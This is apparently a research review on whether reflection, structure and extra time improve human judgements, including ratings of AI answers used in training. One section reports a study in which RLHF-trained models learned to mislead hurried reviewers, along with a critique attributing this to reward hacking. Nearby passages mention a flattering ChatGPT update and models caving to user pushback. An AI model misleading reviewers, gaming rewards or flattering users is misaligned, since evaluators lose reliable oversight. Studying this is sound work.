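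The 2010 trial supports the first account. The residents received no new facts between their quick and reflective diagnoses, so those who corrected an error must already have known enough to do so, unless they made a lucky guess. The researchers, quoted in Health Imaging, saw this as further evidence of "flaws in reasoning processes rather than knowledge". But a repeated error does not show that a doctor lacks the knowledge, since she may have it and still fail to use it.

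Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, give more weight to knowledge. They accept that experimenters can induce biases, but say that nobody has established how much these contribute to errors in practice, and that both fast and slow thinking produce errors. Teaching doctors to recognise biases has not reduced errors, but helping them reorganise their knowledge has had small, consistent benefits. Mamede co-wrote the paper, so the two accounts don't come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

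*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute comparably to diagnostic failure. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, published the same month, goes further and argues that a decade of evidence has overturned the case for teaching doctors reflection as a general skill.

Deliberate reflection may work partly by drawing on what a doctor already knows. A doctor has to know what a disease normally looks like to list the findings that are missing. This would explain why residents benefit more than students, who know less. If the same is true of people who judge AI output, a structured form would mostly help reviewers who know the subject.

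### Automated comments on peer reviews

Peer review has no answer key, but reviewers of research papers write down their reasons and give scores, so researchers can see whether a prompt changes the reasons, the scores or both. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers selected 22,467 reviews for automated feedback and left 22,364 as controls.

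About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared it with the paper. Two copies of the model drafted comments, and further copies merged them, checked them and removed trivial ones. The comments dealt with three kinds of problem:

- Vague criticism, such as a statement that the paper was not novel, with no reference to similar work.
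- Questions that the paper already answered.
- Unprofessional remarks about the paper's authors.

One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the system's comments, and reviewers were free to ignore them.

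The system sent comments on 18,946 reviews. It found nothing worth raising in another 2,692, and its comments on a further 829 failed automated quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those without comments, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the comments increased the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

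| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Average length of authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewer's response | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviewers who received comments and revised their reviews lengthened them by 80 words on average. To measure quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew these 100 from reviews by people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe all revisions. The judges may also have favoured longer reviews. Earlier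 research cited in the paper found that people who rate peer reviews are highly susceptible to this bias.

The comments led many reviewers to rewrite their reasons, but very few to change their scores. Neither average score changes nor acceptance rates differed significantly between the groups. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did in the money-sharing experiment, but here the share of reviewers who changed any score before the authors replied rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

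This is roughly what the system was meant to do. Zou and Thakkar write in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, that it was designed to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against papers. It had no access to the scores, and nearly all of its comments concerned vagueness. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that showed it. A reviewer who is asked to explain why a paper lacks novelty can write a better paragraph and keep the same score, but she has a reason to change the score if she learns that the paper includes an experiment she thought was missing.

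### New evidence and old scores

Reviewers might also keep their scores because of anchoring, where they start from their first number and adjust it too little. At the NeurIPS 2016 conference, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of reviews after authors replied, but that could be because most of the replies were weak.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, to review a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. The paper's main result was in an animated chart. Half the participants saw the animation, which ended with a large improvement, while the other half saw only its first frame, which showed a tiny one.

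After participants in the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the full animation and could revise their scores. The experimenter blamed a technical fault because reviewers might reasonably have marked the paper down for a mistake by its authors. Without anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the group that saw the animation from the start.

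| Score | First frame only | Same people, after the animation | Animation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either score. The revised scores for quality of evidence, which the animation affected most directly, were slightly higher than the control group's. The overall score is much less informative. The gap to close was only 0.52 points, and the 95% margin of error on the final comparison was nearly 0.6 points, so the result is compatible with no anchoring or a great deal of it.

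Only 28% of the participants who saw the new evidence changed their overall score, and 41% changed their score for the quality of evidence. Those who changed their overall score raised it by one or two points, which was enough to close three quarters of the average gap. The low change rates don't necessarily show that most reviewers were stubborn, because keeping a score can be the right response when new evidence matters only a little to the overall verdict.

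In the headline experiment, giving a hurried first answer seemed to make some people stick to it, but they received no new evidence before answering again. Peer reviewers at a real conference may also have more reason to defend a score than the participants in this trial did, because colleagues can see it. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out this social pressure.

### A general instruction or a specific task

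A reviewer who is told to think carefully still has to decide what to think about, and she may return to the evidence that first convinced her. A structured task directs her to evidence she would otherwise have overlooked, such as a symptom that doesn't fit her diagnosis. Similarly, in experiments with the general public, training on specific traps raised scores, while an instruction to rely on reason did not.

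The medical evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because different trials tested the two approaches. For the comparison between fast and reflective instructions, with about 100 residents in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size is roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so it can't rule out a benefit of 0.20, the pooled estimate for reasoning tools. Structured reflection also takes time, and according to the review of errors in emergency medicine, it is unclear whether residents in one experiment benefited from less bias or only from having longer to assess the case.

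A better trial would randomly assign doctors to three groups. One group would answer quickly and then answer again immediately. The other two would get the same amount of extra time before their second answer, one with a general instruction to reflect and the other with a form for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. If doctors using the form did better than those given the general instruction, neither the extra time nor the second attempt could explain the difference.

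Reflecting on a written case is also easier than reflecting at work, because somebody has already collected the relevant findings. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* that emergency doctors look after several patients at once, often with incomplete information, and that up to one in five diagnoses in emergency departments may be wrong. A doctor there may gain more from ordering another test than from reconsidering the results she has.

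Reviewers who check AI answers against a source could fill in a form that asks them to find each quotation, write down the strongest evidence against each answer, and note anything a correct answer should contain that this one lacks. Software could complete part of the form. The ICLR system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, but a version meant to correct verdicts would have to find factual mistakes much more often. The completed forms would record which evidence each reviewer had weighed, and a developer could train a model on these records and the final verdicts to predict reflective judgements.

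## Studies of people who rate AI output

Projects that collect labels on AI answers rarely ask the same reviewer to judge the same answer twice. A single label can't show whether the reviewer had a settled preference, formed a passing impression or guessed. Without repeat labels, it's also hard to tell what reflection adds, because people change some of their judgements even when nobody asks them to think harder.

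### How much labels change without reflection

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better.

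These figures are rough because they come from only ten people, but they show why a change rate needs a comparison group. If reviewers changed 35% of their slight preferences after writing down reasons, writing them down might have had no effect, since about 41% changed in this study without any prompt.

Instability also limits how well any model can predict a label. Let s be the share of repeated answers that match. If each answer is an independent draw from a fixed leaning towards one side, a model that knew every leaning exactly would predict a fresh answer correctly at most this often:

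(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

The limit is about 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones, ignoring the scale's middle option. Reflection would raise this limit if it made answers more stable, even on questions with no correct answer.

In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many labels don't record preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from a reviewer who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
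- A constructed preference is a view she puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a badly designed task or a misreading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks to look for non-attitudes: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking about the same value through different items. None of these would catch a reviewer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while her colleagues take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because her answers would be consistent.

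They applied the first two checks to PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt and the answer were identical. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares describe only cases in which people had contradicted themselves, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all labels. The researchers also classified cases by their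 content, assuming that a greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference, which makes any inconsistent rating of a greeting a non-attitude almost by definition.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers considered three pairs of requests equivalent, but the same person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technical version.

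Reflection would probably affect these kinds of answer differently. Rereading could correct a misreading, and thinking for longer might make a constructed preference more stable, because the reviewer might consider the same things each time. But a reviewer who has no view about a greeting is unlikely to form one by thinking about it for ten minutes.

### What happens when a project removes inconsistent reviewers

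When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent reviewers from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. These reviewers tended to rate requests as less harmful than others did, so their errors did not cancel out. The average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the reviewers differed by 13.2 points.

The paper's abstract describes those 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent reviewers, but the results section describes them as the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the reviewers. If both halves rated similar numbers of items, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

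It is also unclear whether the flipped verdicts are better. Someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so a consistency filter may favour harsh reviewers whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on the labels. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who had passed attention checks. A project would therefore have to repeat some items to find its inconsistent reviewers.

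### Swapped preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether reviewers notice when somebody swaps their choices. He recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked the participant to explain the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, with a heading that called it the participant's choice.

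Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after participants had chosen, so their original labels were intact and the 91% is not a label error rate. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some may have forgotten which unfamiliar paragraph they had picked. Others probably noticed but said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness and nine people who had never objected to a swap described it in a later questionnaire.

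The result is a bigger problem for written reasons. People's justifications for answers they had rejected were indistinguishable in length and timing from their justifications for answers they had chosen. A reason written after choosing is therefore weak evidence of why the reviewer chose. This fits the puzzle experiment in which explaining a five-second answer brought no improvement over the controls. Wu suggests that reviewers should state their criteria before they commit to an answer, but he did not test this.

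He did test which labels matter most. In one version of a training dataset, he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate, and in another, the labels on the 30% that were easiest. A small reward model trained on the first version reversed 40% of its rankings of new pairs, compared with 23% for the second. People also contradict themselves most often on the hardest pairs, so these look like the best place to spend extra reviewing time, provided that more thought can settle them.

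AI judges would introduce a different problem, because they often change their choice when someone disagrees. When Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost always corrected him. But when he said he thought the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it in 91% of cases.

### Training reviewers to use a chosen rule

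A developer can also change the rule that reviewers apply. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple computer game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. The participants then compared short stretches of driving and chose the better one.

The researchers wanted people to follow one of two rules. The points rule favours the stretch that earns more points. The regret rule favours the stretch that loses less compared with the best possible play:

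regret = best total from the start − (points earned + best total from the end)

Suppose each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the goal is worth 50. The vehicle starts seven moves from the goal. On path A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and on path B it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none. No other coins are within reach. Path A scores −1 and path B scores −3, so A is better under the points rule. A ends ten moves from the goal and B ends four moves from it, so A's regret is 43 − (−1 + 40) = 4 and B's is 43 − (−3 + 46) = 0. B is therefore better under the regret rule.

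The experiments tested three interventions. One displayed each path's points or regret. Another taught people to calculate that figure and let them practise with feedback. The last changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule.

| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention, control) | Control | Intervention |
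|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Points | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
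| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the figures or teaching people to calculate them had large effects, mostly on the points rule, which people followed less often to begin with. Changing the question moved people towards the points rule by about 10 percentage points and had no clear effect on regret. The statistical tests treated several hundred choices as independent, although only nine or ten people in each group made them, so the smaller effects are less certain than the tests suggest.

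Reviewers can evidently learn a way of judging, and in most of the experiments an algorithm that assumed the intended rule also learned the game's scoring better from their choices. But a closer match to that rule shows only that people judged as the researchers intended. Without intervention, their choices fitted the regret rule better than the points rule, so training them to use points moved them away from how they naturally judged. A developer could use the same methods to make reviewers check facts before style, or favour whatever its algorithm handles most easily.

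People who had learned to compute regret explicitly and then moved to a different game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the points rule. They also matched the regret rule no more often than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to estimate regret intuitively instead. They also note that the rules mostly give the same result when a reviewer judges a single AI answer, so the method may be more useful for long conversations or multi-step tasks.

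### A second look, more time and written reasons

No experiment appears to have isolated how reflection affects people's ratings of AI answers. That would require groups of reviewers to judge the same answers with the same information and number of attempts, differing only in the reflection prompt. Existing studies use material other than AI answers or change several things at once.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) came closest. For each of three tasks, about 10 to 15 non-expert workers in India answered questions, then saw the same questions again beside an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The earlier answer was either their own or a colleague's. In one task, workers read a film review and inferred the rating its writer had given, from 1 to 10. In another, they picked the reasoning behind a given answer to a maths problem. In the third,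 they answered questions about the order of events in a text.

| Task | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (mean squared error) | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Reasoning behind maths answers (correct) | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Order of events (correct) | 38.2% | 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, but there was no comparison group of people who answered twice without seeing an earlier answer. Squared error on film ratings fell by 18%, but better thinking may explain little of this gain, because averaging two unbiased, equally good guesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.64 would reduce the error by the same amount. Averaging can't explain the 5-point gain on the multiple-choice maths task, so that gain is better evidence for reflection, although practice could also have contributed.

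Agreement between workers also rose on every task. However, the second-round figures include answers from people who had just read a colleague's answer and explanation, which would tend to increase agreement.

Language models that went through the same procedure did not improve consistently, and all five main models became worse at rating films. The instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier answer caused part of this decline, since a more neutral instruction reduced it. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model asked to reconsider its answer will do what a person would.

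*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also found that people with enough time were better than people in a hurry at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But among those with enough time, people who could consult a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. The people with a model may have relied on it instead of checking credibility themselves. The difference was modest, though, and the task did not involve rating AI answers.

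AI assistance seems more useful where reviewers can check facts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched existing human labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. A procedure that combined a language model's labels with human curation matched them on 87% and 77%. The improvement came more from information than from reflection, and the existing labels could themselves be wrong.

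A model that helps reviewers can also persuade them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that people's ratings of an answer's plausibility shifted when they read a language model's arguments for or against it. A reviewer who changes her label after reading such an argument may have reflected on it or merely accepted it.

Older evidence from web search is more encouraging about written reasons. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgements of how relevant web pages were to search queries, and required workers to support a rating with a passage from the page. This made the judgements more reliable, and experienced workers took hardly any longer. Copying a passage is quicker than writing an explanation, which the puzzle experiment required, and it forces a reviewer to find evidence in the text. It may also deter people from clicking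 at random, so part of the benefit may come from more effort rather than deeper thought.

### What quick reviewers miss

Mouse tracking gives some idea of how people read when nobody prompts them to reflect. Reviewers in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tended to skip the later part of AI answers, especially answers they rejected, and to reread the ones they chose. Stopping early is reasonable if the first paragraph is plainly wrong, but a reviewer who skips the end of an answer can't catch an error there. The paper suggests asking comprehension questions about the endings, which would be a quick and specific way to prompt reflection.

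Reviewers can also mistake surface features for quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive AI answers sounded and found that this distorted how many factual errors reviewers saw. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and were more satisfied with detailed answers that had many references, even when their credibility was doubtful. The evaluators' misreadings and disagreements persisted in a later, more analytical round. Even when they all gave the same score, they explained it differently.

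The effect of an AI answer's length is hard to separate from the effect of the time spent reading it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how length affects people's ability to detect errors, but longer answers also took longer to read. Any effect of length could therefore come from the extra reading time, effort or content.

These weaknesses become more serious if training makes a model better at exploiting them. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, hurried reviewers accepted more wrong answers after the model had trained on human approval. If that is typical, quick labels would become less reliable as training continued, even if the reviewers worked exactly as before, and a project couldn't assume that the error rate it measured with one model would hold for the next.

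However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic.

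The critique mainly concerns how the model came to write misleading answers, not whether those answers misled people. The 2024 experiment is still evidence that reviewers with three minutes can accept most of a model's wrong answers when the model defends them well, but it is now much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues don't question that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025.

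### Slow answers that seem more thoughtful

Reviewers can respond to features that aren't in the text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for three writing or advice tasks. They randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began to appear. Everyone then rated the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities.

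| Rating | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

Both longer delays raised the rating for thoughtfulness. Raters also found answers delayed by 9 seconds more useful than those delayed by 2 seconds (6.44 compared with 6.19), but the 20-second delay had no significant effect on usefulness. Delay did not detectably affect the other five ratings, including trust. Because the study tested seven ratings, the usefulness result could be due to chance (p = 0.028). The evidence for thoughtfulness is somewhat stronger (p = 0.007).

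NYU Tandon's summary of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response feel more thoughtful and useful". Participants wrote their own prompts, so the responses were not identical, but GPT-4o wrote all of them, and random assignment should have evened out most differences in quality. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. This resembles the preference for slow thinkers in the reasoning studies.

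A developer who compares a fast model with a slow one in live conversations could therefore mistake waiting time for quality, and a reward model trained on the labels could learn the same mistake. Showing both answers in full at the same time would remove the difference in waiting time. Delaying the AI's answers is also a poor way to make reviewers reflect, since only five of the 140 people described using the wait productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

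## The Oxford and Ought project to predict slow judgements

If reflective labels cost too much to collect for every item, a developer can collect a few and train a model to predict the rest. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the first direct attempt to do this. Owain Evans worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, a non-profit that wanted to use machine learning for tasks that require thinking and reflection. The project drew on Christiano's idea of considered judgement and was under way by 2016, when *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) listed it among the work of Evans, who had a $227,212 grant to study how AI could infer human values.

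One of the paper's examples is a student looking for a video lecture. A website can recommend lectures that people click on and like, but clicks and likes mostly reflect quick judgements. The student would rather have the opinion of someone who had tracked down the lecturer's sources. If each such check takes five hours, collecting millions of them is impractical. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans argued that a system trained on easily collected signals might at first do well by the standard of slow judgements but would eventually diverge from it. He wanted a method based on slow judgements that was competitive with such a system, running at a similar speed and not taking much longer to train.

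### Many quick answers and a few slow ones

The plan was to collect quick judgements on most questions and slow ones on a few, then train a model to recognise when a quick judgement is a good substitute for a slow one. Evans illustrated this with an imaginary reviewer, Alice, who gives the probability that each of several political claims is true and can revise her answers over time.

| Claim | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s |
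|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Alice's quick answer to the first claim is as good as her slow one, so paying her to think for nine minutes would be a waste. Her quick answers to the other three claims are all 50%, which doesn't indicate what her slow answers will be. A model needs other information to predict those, such as what other people said about the same claim or how Alice usually changes her mind.

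Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the quick answers as noisy labels or as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a model from fitting a handful of slow labels too closely. Ought also saw the work as a small test of distillation, in which a fast model learns to predict the results of a slower process, such as a person thinking with help. If that worked, a system could make thousands of human-like slow judgements a second.

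### Collecting the judgements

Existing datasets of film reviews or referees' scores contain slow judgements, but no quick judgements by the same people. They also don't record whether a referee spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper. The team therefore built a web app, ThinkAgain, with two main tasks.

In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1.45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has over 12 million people, so this could only be true if the angle were below about 1.25 degrees. The angle is far larger, and a person who notices this can answer without calculating it.

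In the political task, people judged claims that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had already examined, and they could search the web. In one, Mark Zaccaria said that Congressman James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". PolitiFact's verdict was the ground truth.

Everyone gave a probability from 0 to 1 at three stages, keeping or changing the earlier answer each time.

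| | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium answer | 60 more seconds | 90 more seconds |
| Slow answer | 180 more seconds | 360 more seconds |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgements, all stages | 18,577 | 7,974 |

These were upper limits, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might have taken 30 seconds or less. Some of the slow labels were therefore probably given with little reflection.

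The participants were volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgements. Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration (whether things they called 90% likely were true about 90% of the time). An earlier pilot had used paid online workers, but the team struggled to design payments that would stop people from answering 50% to everything or secretly looking up the answers. A third task, the only one without a ground truth, asked machine learning researchers how useful a paper would be for their own work. Too few volunteers took part for the team to use it.

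### Whether the slow answers were better

People often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other. Confident quick answers were less likely to change, as in the experiments on logic puzzles. In the pilot, where people had four stages of increasing length, 12% of answers on political claims crossed from one side of 50% to the other at the second stage, 11% at the third and 5% at the last. The figures for estimation were 13%, 13% and 6%. These rates exclude moves from exactly 50% to a definite view, which were common.

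On the pilot's yes-or-no measure of accuracy, the quickest answers to estimation questions scored 59% and the slowest 79%. Accuracy on political claims rose less, from 56% to 65%. Squared error tended to fall with time on estimation questions. On political claims it tended to rise, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a reviewer who moves from 50% to 90% confidence in a false claim raises her squared error from 0.25 to 0.81.

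In the main study, slow answers were more accurate than quick ones on average, but the difference was smaller than the team had hoped. Everyone who gave a slow answer had already made a quicker guess, so it is unclear whether the early guesses made the slow answers less accurate.

### The prediction task

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives on question q at stage t, where t is 0 for quick, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. A model produces its own estimate, ĥ(q, u, 2), of each slow answer in a test set T. Its score is the mean squared error:

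(1 / |T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

The sum runs over every question-person pair in T, and |T| is the number of pairs. If Alice ends up at 80% and the model predicts 50%, that pair contributes 0.09 to the sum, whether or not the claim is true.

The task resembles the one a film website faces when it predicts your rating of a film from your other ratings and from the ratings of similar people, a technique called collaborative filtering. The difference is that the table of answers has a third dimension, time. Evans and colleagues tried these methods:

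- K-nearest neighbours looks for people whose past answers resemble Alice's and averages what they said about the new question. To fit the three stages into a method built for two dimensions, the team treated Alice at 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as two separate people.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses the same trick. It gives each person and each question a short list of numbers, adjusted until combining the two lists roughly reproduces the known answers, and then combines them in the same way to fill the gaps.
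- Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each person and question, but feeds them into a neural network that outputs all three answers in sequence. A linear version forces the answers to move in a straight line from one stage to the next.
- Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression pools all the answers to a question, ignores who gave them, and uses their trend over time to predict the slow answer.

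None of these methods used the wording of the question. The team tried several language models of the time, but found it hard to train them on so few questions without overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

### Hiding the slow answers

Everyone in the study had given a slow answer to every question they attempted, so the team masked, or deleted, some of the answers before training to simulate a project that could collect only a few slow ones. Under light masking, 60% of question-person pairs kept only the quick answer, 30% kept the quick and medium answers, and 10% kept all three. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90%, 7% and 3%, which left fewer than 190 slow answers on estimation questions and fewer than 80 on political claims.

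If everybody used the full time allowed, a complete set of answers to an estimation question would take 255 seconds. Heavy masking reduces the average to 0.90 × 15 + 0.07 × 75 + 0.03 × 255, or about 26 seconds, roughly a tenth of the original time. The reduction for political claims is almost the same.

According to a footnote, the researchers also removed some earlier answers from the training data. For each slow answer in the test set, they removed the same person's medium answer to that question, and they removed the quick answer 80% of the time. For about four in five test items, the models therefore had no earlier answer from that person to that question, and had to rely on the person's answers to other questions and on other people's answers to the same one. Only about a fifth of the items tested whether a model could read Alice's quick answer and predict whether she would stand by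 it.

Other people's answers were also scarce. If each person gave all three answers, the totals imply an average of 2.6 people per estimation question and only 1.5 per political claim. For many of the political claims in the test set, the models must have had few or no answers from other people to base their predictions on.

### Results

The table shows each method's mean squared error. The last three rows are reference points that did not learn from individual people's answers.

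| Method | Estimation: all slow labels | Light masking | Heavy masking | Politics: all slow labels | Light masking | Heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
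| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

On estimation questions, the best model had 29% less error than a constant guess of 50% when trained on all the slow labels and 19% less under heavy masking, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage at a tenth of the labelling cost. On political claims, the best model had 10% less error than the constant guess with all the slow labels and 7% less under heavy masking. Differences of a thousandth or two mean little, since SVD scored slightly better on estimation under heavy masking than under light masking, and losing data should not improve a model's score.

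The most successful method ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the dataset, because models that learned about individuals should have done better on a good one. They had expected the neural networks to do well, but these barely beat the constant guess on estimation questions, and the linear version did worse than the constant guess under both kinds of masking.

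The project also hoped for models that would "know what they know", making confident predictions only when they had grounds for them. A single average of squared errors can't show whether any model did this.

### Predicting a person and predicting the truth

The last row of the table describes a hypothetical model that always predicts that people will give the correct answer with complete confidence. It did far worse than a model that always predicted 50%. Suppose a claim is true and Alice, after eight minutes, puts it at 60%. The first model predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.16, while the second has a squared error of 0.01.

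Because this model predicts the truth, its score is also the mean squared error of people's own answers. On political claims, the error of their slow answers was 0.242, even after several minutes with a search engine. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A model that predicted their slow answers perfectly would have had the same error as they did.

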